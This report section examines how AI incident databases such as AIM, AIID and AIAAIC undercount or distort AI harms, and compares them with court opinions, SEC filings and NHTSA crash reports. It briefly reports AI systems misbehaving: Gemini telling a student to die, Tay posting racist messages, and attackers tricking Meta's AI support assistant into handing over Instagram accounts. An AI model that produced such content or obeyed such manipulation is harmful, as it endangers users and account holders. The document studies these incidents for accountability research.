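In February 2026 the OECD sorted AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks each theme's share of coverage over time and finds that some shares grew, some declined and others rose and fell intermittently. These shares help show where journalists' attention has moved, but not whether a kind of harm has become rarer, because a theme's share can fall while its number of entries rises. If privacy had 50 of 200 entries in one year and 75 of 500 in the next, its share would drop from 25% to 15%.

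The total number of entries has grown. AIM was adding an average of about 330 a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The front-page totals for the summer of 2026 imply about 580 a month, although the earlier figure may not include hazards. In a January 2026 conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the OECD's team reported that incidents were increasing in number but remained a stable share of all AI news events. By June, the front page said that share had fallen.

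A monthly count measures how much news about AI harm appears, including news about old harm, so it can rise even when the number of new cases does not. Suppose that 100 new cases occur every year, and that each leads to one further entry in each of the next two years as lawsuits and hearings follow. AIM would record 100 entries in the first year, 200 in the second and 300 in the third.

The share of AI news has a different weakness, because it also depends on how much other AI news is published. If harms doubled while stories about AI products and investment also doubled, the share would stay the same.

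Media attention can also bias a count in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which develops an incident index for insurance, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while incidents become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the paper. The paper discusses AIID, but AIM depends on the news at least as heavily.

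Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test a news-based trend, because California requires companies to report their crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues) used AIID's records to infer which phase of a six-phase life cycle the incidents had reached. The results agreed with the mandatory reports little better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). AIM has more data than AIID, but its follow-up stories would make it harder to tell when harms occurred.

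The OECD changed its method in November 2024, so comparisons between the periods before and after need particular care. It is reclassifying older entries with the new method, but until it finishes, part of any difference between the two periods could come from the change in method.

### How much each database covers

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to compare incidents with companies' financial filings. They used language models to remove AIM entries that involved no actual harm from AI and to merge records of the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129, or 68%, came from AIM alone.

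AIM's wide reach explains much of this difference. The sixteen entries on its front page in June came from thirteen countries, and nobody had to find and submit the articles. But the 68% probably overstates AIM's contribution. To find duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues mainly compared records dated within 45 days of each other. They also joined records that shared an article, which would catch some later coverage, but a lawsuit that followed an incident by two months could still count as a separate incident. They instructed the models to keep records apart in doubtful cases, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. That was a reasonable choice for their study, but it favours the database with the most duplicates.

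#### Estimating the incidents that no database has

Researchers who have two incomplete lists of the same population can sometimes estimate its full size. Ecologists do this with animals that they catch, mark and release. The formula is

estimated total = (size of list one × size of list two) ÷ number on both lists

If AIM had included a quarter of the incidents in AIID and AIAAIC, and an incident's chance of being in AIM did not depend on whether it was in the other two, AIM would presumably have included a quarter of all incidents. The total would be four times the size of AIM's list.

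The published totals do not separate the AIID and AIAAIC incidents that AIM also found from those it missed, so the overlap is unknown. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed overlap | Size of AIM's list | Size of the other list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,629 | 2,872 | about 38,100 |
| 1,000 | 7,129 | 2,872 | about 20,500 |
| 2,000 | 8,129 | 2,872 | about 11,700 |

Even with the right overlap, the estimate would tend to be too low, because the databases use many of the same news sources. A famous case is likely to be in both lists and an obscure one in neither. For example, if there were 10,000 incidents, 2,000 might receive wide coverage and 8,000 very little. If each list included 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, it would have 1,600 + 400 = 2,000 incidents. The lists would share 64% of the first group and 0.25% of the second, or 1,280 + 20 = 1,300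 incidents. The formula would then give 2,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,300, or about 3,077, less than a third of the true number.

Duplicates and false entries have the opposite effect, because they make a list longer without adding to the overlap. The two errors could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. This kind of calculation also cannot account for a category of harm that never reaches the news.

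*RiskNet* (2026) searched the news more widely and grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, about six times the number in the pooled databases. Almost 30% of these incidents had only one report. Its criteria for an "AI risk incident" may be looser, and its automatic grouping could split one case into several, so the difference cannot be taken as a count of the incidents that AIID, AIAAIC and AIM missed.

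### Influencing a database without editors

Larkfield would have to influence the news coverage, because it could not email AIM's editors about a title. AIM's rules make some kinds of coverage especially useful to Larkfield. Suppose that one local newspaper documents the rejected nurses, and four other outlets print Larkfield's statement that it is reviewing "possible concerns". If the models classify those four articles as hazards, they outnumber the investigation, and the event drops out of the incident count. The summary might also omit the local newspaper's findings, because o3-mini works from only three articles and favours higher-ranked outlets.

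A company could also shape the summary by issuing a statement in the first few days, because AIM generates the summary when it adds the entry. A correction in September would probably produce a new entry and leave the old one unchanged, which could also hurt Larkfield if the original story was wrong.

A litigant or campaign group could raise the count by spacing out its announcements, because every hearing, report or court filing gives journalists a new event to cover. The April 2026 entry about Adam Raine appeared because his mother was campaigning openly and legitimately for legislation. But an organisation that wanted to make a company look worse could do the same without submitting anything to AIM.

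The monitor uses OpenAI's models to help decide whether stories about OpenAI's products count as incidents, which creates another possible conflict of interest. There is no sign that the models favour the company, and they classified Raine's death as an incident. The OECD could test for subtler bias by running the same articles through a competitor's model.

Automation makes such a test easy to run, and it lets the OECD correct a repeated error across thousands of entries at once. AIID's editors would need months to reread that many records. Outsiders have a harder time checking AIM's entries because it offers no bulk download. Mengesha and colleagues had to export the entries in batches of at most 100 and combine them before they could look for duplicates.

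## Harms to workers and other harms the records miss

A policymaker who wants evidence on how AI harms workers will struggle to get it from either AIID or AIM. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tried using both databases on 1 August 2024, focusing mainly on American workplaces.

### Searching two databases for workers

AIM tagged entries by the groups they affected. Ledford searched for entries tagged "workers" in the United States since January 2023 and found 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The tag was broad, covering both people whose jobs AI was replacing and people who build AI systems under pressure. AIM had also marked 35% of the 600 as "future threats", compared with 25% of its entries overall, so only about 390 concerned harm that had reportedly already happened.

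AIID had no such filter. Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents, with their 3,545 reports, and searched the text for seven terms. An incident counted as labour-related only if a matching report showed that AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace. This left 57 incidents, or 8% of the database.

| Search term | Incidents found | Labour-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| scheduling | 6 | 6 | 100% |
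| workplace | 37 | 22 | 59% |
| firing | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| unemployment | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| hiring | 44 | 21 | 48% |
| worker death | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| compensation | 33 | 11 | 33% |

Some incidents matched several terms, so the third column adds up to more than 57. No single term worked well. "Scheduling" returned nothing irrelevant but only 6 of the 57 incidents. "Compensation" often returned settlements with consumers.

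The true number of labour incidents in AIID was probably higher than 57. Fewer than a third of the reports attached to the 57 incidents contained any of the seven search terms, so the search could easily have missed an incident with only one or two reports. The number also depends on how Ledford defined a labour incident. Ledford left out errors in unemployment benefits, for example, but treated a performer's face and voice as part of their labour.

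Journalists' choice of angle makes the search harder. Suppose Larkfield also sells software that sets nurses' shifts, and exhausted nurses start making mistakes. If the local newspaper treats this as a story about patient safety, AIID's record may list the patients as the harmed party and never mention overwork. A researcher looking for harm to workers would then miss the incident, even though the newspaper's account was complete.

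Ledford blames much of the problem on the categories. The Georgetown classification scheme, whose labels many AIID incidents carry, has a label for the data that goes into a system but leaves out the people who produced it. When a chatbot replaces the staff of a helpline for people with eating disorders, the scheme's label for the system's task is "chatbot", which doesn't record the emotional work the staff did. To describe the 57 incidents, Ledford had to invent 33 new labels, including overwork, unreasonable job expectations and the lack of any way for a human to override the system.

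This kind of gap is relatively easy to close because the reports are already in the database. The general classes that AIID's editors add should help with new incidents. Atherton and McGregor give "women job applicants" as an example of a harmed group. Somebody would still have to retag the older records.

Neither of Ledford's counts shows how many workplace harms are missing from the databases. Estimating that number requires a source that does not depend on the same news coverage.

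### Comparing incidents with court opinions

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) compares the topics of US federal judges' written opinions on artificial intelligence with AIID's incidents as of March 2026. Yu and Hutson found 727 opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, removed 168 in which it was not central to the dispute, and sorted the rest by topic. The opinions and AIID's incidents differed substantially in which harms appeared and how often.

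Of the court opinions classified by topic, 29% concerned intellectual property and about 5% concerned discrimination. The initial list of expected topics included the displacement of labour, but so few cases fitted that topic that it was dropped. Workers who lose their jobs to AI therefore rarely appear in these court records either.

Replacing an employee with software is usually legal, so there is often nothing to sue over, and a small number of court cases doesn't show that few workers have lost their jobs to AI. Yu and Hutson conclude that the cases reflect which harms existing law recognises more than where AI has done harm. Court opinions and incident databases can therefore miss the same harm for different reasons.

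The differences between the sources also do not measure the share of harms that AIID misses. One lawsuit can produce several opinions, or none if the parties settle early, while AIID would normally attach everything about it to one incident. A single person also matched the two sets of categories, and another might have matched them differently. Abraham and colleagues' comparison with California's crash reports does not measure that share either, because it tested trends rather than counting how many of the crashes AIID contained.

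A more direct test would be to draw 100 complaints about automated hiring at random from a regulator's files and look for each one in AIID. If 3 of them were there, AIID's true coverage of such complaints would probably be between about 1% and 9%. The test would take little effort and would measure coverage of at least one kind of harm, but it would miss applicants who never complained because they did not know that software had rejected them.

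### Slow harm

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) notes that AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires the event to be "sudden". Harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear in either database.

AIID records the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a single incident, Incident 101, which Paeth and colleagues cite under the year 2018. They report that, after false accusations of fraud, many children went into foster care and the scandal brought down the government. A chart of incidents per year would count the scandal the same as a robot knocking over a toddler.

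A government's resignation also attracts unusual attention. If a similar system had wrongly accused fifty families in one town, each family could have been harmed just as badly, but the case might never have made national news. The Dutch case shows that harm that builds slowly can enter a database, though late and perhaps only when it is enormous.

Children's use of AI raises the same problem. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving minors, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Where the reports allowed, they classified each incident by the main type of harm to the individual child. Sexualised depictions (316) and sexual exploitation (131) made up a third of all incidents. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69.

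Emotional dependence on a chatbot may be harder to record as an incident than a fake nude image circulating in a school, which has a date, a victim and often a police investigation. Jiao and colleagues describe how a companion app could make a child dependent over several weeks without sending a single message that broke the rules. They argue that such harms are "structurally underreported" and warn readers not to conclude from their figures that sexualisation is the greater problem.

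They are probably right, but they did not measure the gap. That would take a survey of children or their parents, and the study contains no child's own account. The figures also suggest that slow harm sometimes gets recorded. Addiction and compulsive use was the largest type of psychological harm in the collection, ahead of self-harm. One possible reason is that lawsuits and official investigations give journalists a dated event to write about, even when the harm took years. If so, the number of addiction records would depend heavily on how willing lawyers and regulators were to act.

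The proportions could also shift if the collection counts some stories more than once. AIM, which supplied 86% of the incidents, tends to split one story into several entries. The researchers removed duplicates, but they warn that the databases may still record related events separately.

### Harm spread over many people

Some harm is impossible to see in any individual case. Suppose 100,000 people apply for jobs through Larkfield's software, which wrongly marks down some good candidates, so that only 9,000 people get an interview instead of 10,000. Of the 91,000 people rejected, 90,000 would have been rejected anyway, so the chance that the software made the difference for any one of them is about 1.1%.

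No rejected applicant could show that they would probably have got an interview without Larkfield's software, so an editor who applied the but-for test to one applicant would have to turn the case down. A statistical study could reveal the harm clearly, but AIID would normally file such a study as an issue, and anyone who counts only incidents will miss the harm.

The rule is well justified because it keeps out the general stories that inflate AIM's count. Atherton and McGregor also allow an incident where a source describes a particular deployment with traceable decisions. But under the rule, the harms that affect the most people can have the least effect on the totals.

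AIID seems to have become stricter about counting harms to society as incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that it did so even when no one could identify a harmed individual. Their example was Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Under the 2026 guide, an editor might well file the same story as an issue. Someone comparing incidents from before and after the change could mistake the change in filing for a decline in harm to society. The simplest precaution is to search the issues as well.

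### Countries and languages

The records skew towards the United States. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024. The United States had 424, or 47%, followed by the United Kingdom with 59 and China with 53. India had 21. AIID had no country field at the time, but the news sites that had supplied the most reports were all English-language outlets, led by the *Guardian* with 143.

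India has about four times as many people as the United States, so AIAAIC had more than 80 times as many incidents per person for the United States as for India. Americans probably used more AI, and AIAAIC's country field can refer to where a system came from, so the failure of an American product abroad may count as American. These explanations seem unlikely to account for the whole difference, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from harms in India that AIAAIC missed.

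Other evidence on this point is weaker because it rests on informed judgment. Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to over-represent wealthy countries and English-language reporting, and Jiao and colleagues say much the same about all three databases. Jiao and colleagues did not record the country of each incident, so researchers cannot use their collection to check the claim.

Atherton's work on Kosovo, which added at least fifteen incidents to AIID in three months, is still the best indication of what a wider search can achieve. Relative to population, that is at least six times as many as AIAAIC had in 2024 for the United States, the country that dominates the records. The databases differ and the numbers are small, but one editor's search was enough to produce this higher rate, so a low count may mean only that nobody has looked for incidents.

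However, these election-related records provide little evidence about whether Kosovo's employers or banks use AI in harmful ways, because the local press may not report those harms either. AIID's guide calls for searches in other languages only "when feasible", which is reasonable for such a small team, but coverage will probably keep growing unevenly as a result.

### Harm that outsiders or victims cannot see

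Translation does not help databases capture harms that are never disclosed outside an organisation. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They expected under-reporting of faults that companies find while developing a system, because companies have little reason to publicise them. They also expected under-reporting of unauthorised AI use by employees and students, who have good reason to hide it. Both expectations are plausible, but they come from the paper's discussion of its limitations, and the study does not estimate how many such cases exist.

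Whether an incident comes to light depends heavily on someone else noticing it. Li and colleagues classified 80 incidents as involving undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI. Some became known because the recipients could see a change. Several magazines, for instance, closed their online submission pages after receiving large numbers of poor AI-written stories. A manager who quietly used a chatbot to write a bad performance review would leave far fewer clues.

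Victims may also not know that AI was involved. In one AIID case, a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A patient whose sepsis went undetected could not have known that the software should have raised an alarm. Independent researchers could see the pattern because they had many patients' outcomes to compare with the predictions. The developer's spokesperson pointed out that hospitals could adjust the model themselves, according to *From Incidents to Insights*.

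First-hand reports might fill some of these gaps, but they have added little so far. AIID accepts a victim's social media post as evidence, but this helps only people who know that AI harmed them and are willing to say so in public. The sepsis patient would not know, and an employee who fears dismissal might not be willing. Companies could report both kinds of harm themselves, but AIID's attempt to collect their accounts has produced almost nothing.

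### Who is named, who is harmed and who responds

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed the 962 incidents that AIID contained in March 2025. They sorted the victims into overlapping groups. Members of the public going about ordinary life, such as walking down a street or voting, were harmed in 39% of incidents, users of the system in 35%, and vulnerable people in 34%.

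The researchers listed 16 large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Tesla and OpenAI, and found that at least one was a developer or deployer in 35% of incidents. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of the incidents in AIID, and neither was known in 9.4%. About four-fifths of the incidents where neither was known involved deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people.

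AIID began tagging responses to incidents in 2023, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. By March 2025, editors had tagged 163 reports, attached to 48 incidents. Only five of the reports met AIID's own definition of an official public response from a developer or deployer, and none appeared to have been submitted to AIID by a company. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The other 158 were mostly comments that companies had given to journalists, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

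The incidents that drew the most reaction were often those with no one obvious to blame. In the autumn of 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of female students had circulated among their classmates. Police had not recovered any of the images, and AIID could not name the developer or the deployer. But parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old student went to Washington to campaign for a new law, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. The incident has 21 tagged responses.

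Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29% of those with a response, about three times their share of the whole database. Incidents in which a single organisation both built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a response. The researchers conclude that having someone to hold responsible does not make a response more likely.

That conclusion rests on only about 14 incidents (29% of 48). Timing may also explain part of the result. Tagging began just as deepfakes were becoming common, so editors were more likely to tag reactions to deepfakes than reactions to older kinds of incident. The finding that companies rarely give AIID a proper account is much firmer, because it rests on a count of five out of 163.

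### Harms that the records exaggerate

A database can also give some harms too much weight. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In their data, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Google's parent, Alphabet. But large companies also have more users who could be harmed, so a high count alone does not prove that a company is over-represented.

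In Agarwal and Nene's count of AIID's incidents from May 2024, Facebook was the deployer in 36 and the robotaxi company Cruise in 12. Facebook had around three billion users, while Cruise's fleet had fewer than a thousand cars. A robotaxi may well do more harm per hour of use than a news feed, but its crashes are also easier to record because they happen on public streets, where witnesses can see which machine was involved. The database has probably caught a far larger share of Cruise's accidents than of the harm that Facebook's algorithms have done.

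Entertainment may receive too much attention for similar reasons. Ledford found that AIM's incidents affecting workers tended to cluster in the arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes drew heavy news coverage. Warehouse and call-centre workers rarely get such coverage. Ledford did not compare incident counts with the size of each industry's workforce, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

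Editors' interests can also lead a database to overrepresent a topic. AIID had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. *From Incidents to Insights* suggests that this focus could partly reflect the choices of a small team of editors, who had submitted many of the reports.

Deepfakes are the hardest case to judge. Richards, Benn and Zilka examined a group of AIID incidents that included 44 actual or attempted scams, almost all of which used deepfakes. In one, scammers posing as Brad Pitt reportedly took $850,000 from a French interior decorator. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents and found that malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, and that most of the victims had not been using the AI system themselves. By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found mostly accidental harm to the system's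 own users.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy generative AI makes it to harm other people, which is surely part of the explanation. But they also say deepfakes may be over-reported because they are sensational and the public understands them. A fake video of a politician is made to be seen, and the politician has good reason to denounce it, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad financial advice may never mention it. Even if both harms were equally common, the video would be much more likely to enter a database, so we cannot tell from the 198 cases how much of generative AI's harm is malicious.

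## What companies report about their own AI incidents

Companies rarely volunteer the logs and complaints that could fill many of these gaps. But US law requires publicly traded companies to report their main risks to investors, and Allmendinger and colleagues used these reports to check how much of the harm recorded in AIID, AIAAIC and AIM the companies had disclosed.

### Matching incidents to securities filings

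A company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) files an annual report with a section on risk factors, updates it each quarter, and files "current" reports when something important happens. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies from January 2015 to September 2026. In the risk sections, they found 7,495 passages that mentioned AI, of which 2,367 named a type of harm AI might cause.

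They sorted these passages and the incidents into the same 24 types of risk, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They then excluded most of the 9,001 incidents. In 6,771, no company that files with the SEC had provided or run the system, and in another 329, the company had no suitable filing before or after the event. For the remaining 1,901, they checked whether the company's filings already mentioned that type of risk when the incident began, and whether its next filing did.

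| | Mentioned before the incident | Not mentioned before |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not mentioned in the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of harmful AI content in the filings it made before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Neither filing mentioned this type of risk.

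A company's filing can match an incident without mentioning it. Suppose that Larkfield sold shares to the public and warned in its annual report that its AI products "may produce biased results". The rejection of the forty nurses would count as disclosed, although no investor could learn from the warning that anything had happened. The researchers checked 94 matched incidents and found that the passage described the right kind of harm in 89, but 43 of those passages were very general, such as Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed". One of the five mismatches paired Tesla's underperforming factory robots with warnings about its cars. The filings therefore covered at most half of the incidents.

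The language model Claude Opus 5.5 classified all the incidents and passages, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated part of the work. Opus 5.5 agreed closely with a human coder, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages. The two models agreed well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) but less well on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). The human check is small, but it is more informative than the agreement between the two models, because models from the same developer could make the same mistakes.

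### Which harms the filings leave out

The filings covered 67% of system failures, in which an AI system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They covered only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include damage to the supply of reliable information, to democracy and to the distribution of power. Of 169 such incidents, 165 were of a type that the company never mentioned.

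The 2% depends heavily on how finely the risks are sorted:

| Sorting | All incidents missing | System failures missing | Social system harms missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 types of risk | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 broader domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any mention of AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the most detailed categories because, if harms were sorted only into the seven domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as disclosing harm to news outlets. That seems right, but the gap between the two kinds of harm shrinks from 65 percentage points to 13 if any mention of AI harm counts as disclosure.

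Some matches also happen by luck, because a company that lists many risks will probably have mentioned whatever goes wrong. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 1,000 times. Companies had warned of 62% of system failures in advance, compared with 54% in the shuffled data, so most of their apparent foresight about these failures may come from listing many risks. They had warned of only 1% of social system harms, compared with 29% in the shuffled data, and luck cannot explain that difference.

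Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents missing from the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies do not seem to have been learning from their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of risk, only 6% came within a year after it had an incident of that type. About 94% of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI a standard topic for annual reports.

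Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts. Meta had warned investors about this kind of attack in January. It later added AI agents to its risk disclosure but did not acknowledge that such an attack had happened.

These results mostly describe a few very large companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI, TikTok, Anthropic and X are outside the sample because they were not SEC registrants in the study. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, often because nobody could identify the company whose system the scammers had used.

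### Why a missing disclosure need not be concealment

A company has to disclose a risk only if it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Harm to other people counts only if it is also likely to harm the company. Losing most of their search traffic could ruin the Turkish news outlets, but Alphabet's investors would hardly notice, so Alphabet could legally omit the risk.

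Company size also affects what gets disclosed, because an injury that is serious for a warehouse worker has little effect on a large company's share price. Amazon had mentioned the relevant risk in its filings before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72.

Companies also face less legal risk for staying silent about a problem than for giving a misleading warning. Private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. The SEC has reached settlements with Facebook, the publisher Pearson and Altaba, formerly Yahoo, over filings that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened.

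Companies may still have kept expensive risks quiet. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what each company disclosed but not what each incident cost, so they could not tell these risks from undisclosed ones that cost the company little. Linking the incidents to later fines and lawsuits would help to distinguish them. The researchers would prefer companies to disclose serious harm to others as well as risks to investors, a standard called *double materiality*. Regulators could partly achieve this with large fines, which would make harm to the public a risk for shareholders.

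### The fear of lawsuits

AIID would accept an incident account from any company, so securities law cannot explain why companies have sent it so little. AIID's founder, McGregor, had expected companies and governments to build up shared records, and he blames liability for their failure to do so. People who sue over a defective product have to prove harm, which an incident report describes in writing. A court can order a company to hand over its internal documents, so an honest analysis of what went wrong could become the plaintiff's best evidence.

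McGregor thinks the danger is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the parties to about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the result. The risk of such lawsuits gives the companies that best understand AI failures a strong reason not to write about them.

The argument is plausible, but McGregor cites no company's own account of its reasons. Embarrassment would also explain the silence, as would the fact that nobody pays companies to help a public database. McGregor also says that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which a court could demand as well. So the fear of lawsuits does not stop companies from keeping records. It probably has more effect on what they write, especially whether they name a cause.

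Some other industries must report incidents even though they also face lawsuits. Drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, and the agency publishes data from the reports. Airlines must notify federal investigators of accidents, and the law bars the use of the investigators' official reports in lawsuits for damages. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

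In each of these cases, the law requires the company to report. Liability has not made compulsory reporting unworkable, though McGregor may well be right that it discourages voluntary reports. Computer security is the main exception, because software companies often publish flaws in their own products without a legal duty to.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public databases.

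### Compulsory crash reports

Cars provide the best example of compulsory public reporting for AI systems. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a carmaker cannot leave out a crash just because the software switched off a second before impact.

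| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage to property only | Report by the middle of the next month, with exceptions for minor damage | No report |

The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news article or a lawsuit, even if it disputes the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

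NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal details. Companies may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the crash narrative. NHTSA publishes all other fields, including the company's name, the type of vehicle and the severity of any injury.

Coverage can be biased even when reporting is mandatory. In *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page that accompanies its crash data, NHTSA warns that some cars transmit crash data to their maker almost immediately, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. Makers whose cars transmit this data will report more crashes even if their cars are no more dangerous. A carmaker could therefore make its safety record look better by collecting less data, and the order does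 not require it to investigate further after its first report.

Companies also do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel, so readers cannot calculate incident rates from the counts without other sources. The motoring writer Noah Washington counted 697 incidents for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, and 18 for Tesla's automated cars. Comparing these counts directly is misleading because the companies' exposure differs. Fortune (2026) gives Waymo's total as more than 127 million autonomous miles, whereas Tesla had been running robotaxis for less than a year.

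#### The changes since 2025

NHTSA kept the order's basic structure but eased the reporting duties considerably, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Early in the Trump administration, people had publicly speculated that the agency would repeal the order. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. If several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, usually only one has to report. NHTSA also no longer requires reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only reportable consequence was a towed vehicle.

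For automated cars, NHTSA added a $1,000 reporting threshold for property damage. Below it, a company must still report a crash if its car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. But if another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, nobody has to report it. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules alone. NHTSA keeps the older data in a separate archive, which makes the break easy to see.

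The order runs until April 2028, three years after its issue. In 2025 NHTSA planned to propose a permanent version, as Mondaq reported. In May 2026 the agency asked the White House budget office to approve collecting the reports for another three years.

#### What Tesla and Waymo published

Waymo and the other robotaxi operators published detailed narratives of their crashes. Tesla alone withheld every narrative for its automated cars until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists them all. In six of the 17 crashes, somebody hit a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a barricade.

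Until then, readers could not tell the first kind of crash from the second. Electrek had criticised the secrecy but concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault, so Tesla may have damaged its own reputation by hiding them.

The contrast is also relevant to McGregor's argument. If fear of lawsuits were decisive, Waymo and its competitors would presumably have tried to withhold their narratives too. But a car crash leaves witnesses, damage and often a police report, so silence gives the company little protection. A company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice may be the only party with a full record of the exchange, and has much more to gain by keeping quiet.

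Tesla gave a different reason for secrecy, arguing in court that competitors could use the data to judge how well its systems worked, according to The Drive. This is weak evidence about its real motive, because the legal exemption protects commercial secrets and a fear of lawsuits would probably not have qualified. The Washington Post had sued NHTSA for the records, and in April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the software versions and crash narratives were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the third field, on driving conditions, would cause harm (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026).

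Tesla has become more open about its robotaxis, but not about driver assistance in private cars. In October 2025 two Tesla Model 3s, one in Florida and one in Arizona, stopped in live motorway lanes and were hit from behind by other vehicles. Both drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) found that Tesla withheld all three fields in both crash reports. The reports still confirm that driver assistance was on and that the cars had stopped. A journalist at the scene could not have established that driver assistance was on, and without that fact the deaths would have looked like ordinary accidents.

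Companies may also report crashes late. By late September 2025, NHTSA had opened an investigation into numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). A delay doesn't necessarily break the rules, since the deadline depends on when the company learned of the crash. But a researcher who downloads the data too early will still undercount recent crashes, especially for the company that reports most slowly.

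### Legal duties to report AI incidents

The main duties to report incidents with AI systems in general are newer and narrower than the crash rules.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure | Original start August 2026; see below | No |
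| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force since January 2026 | Anonymised summaries from 2027 |
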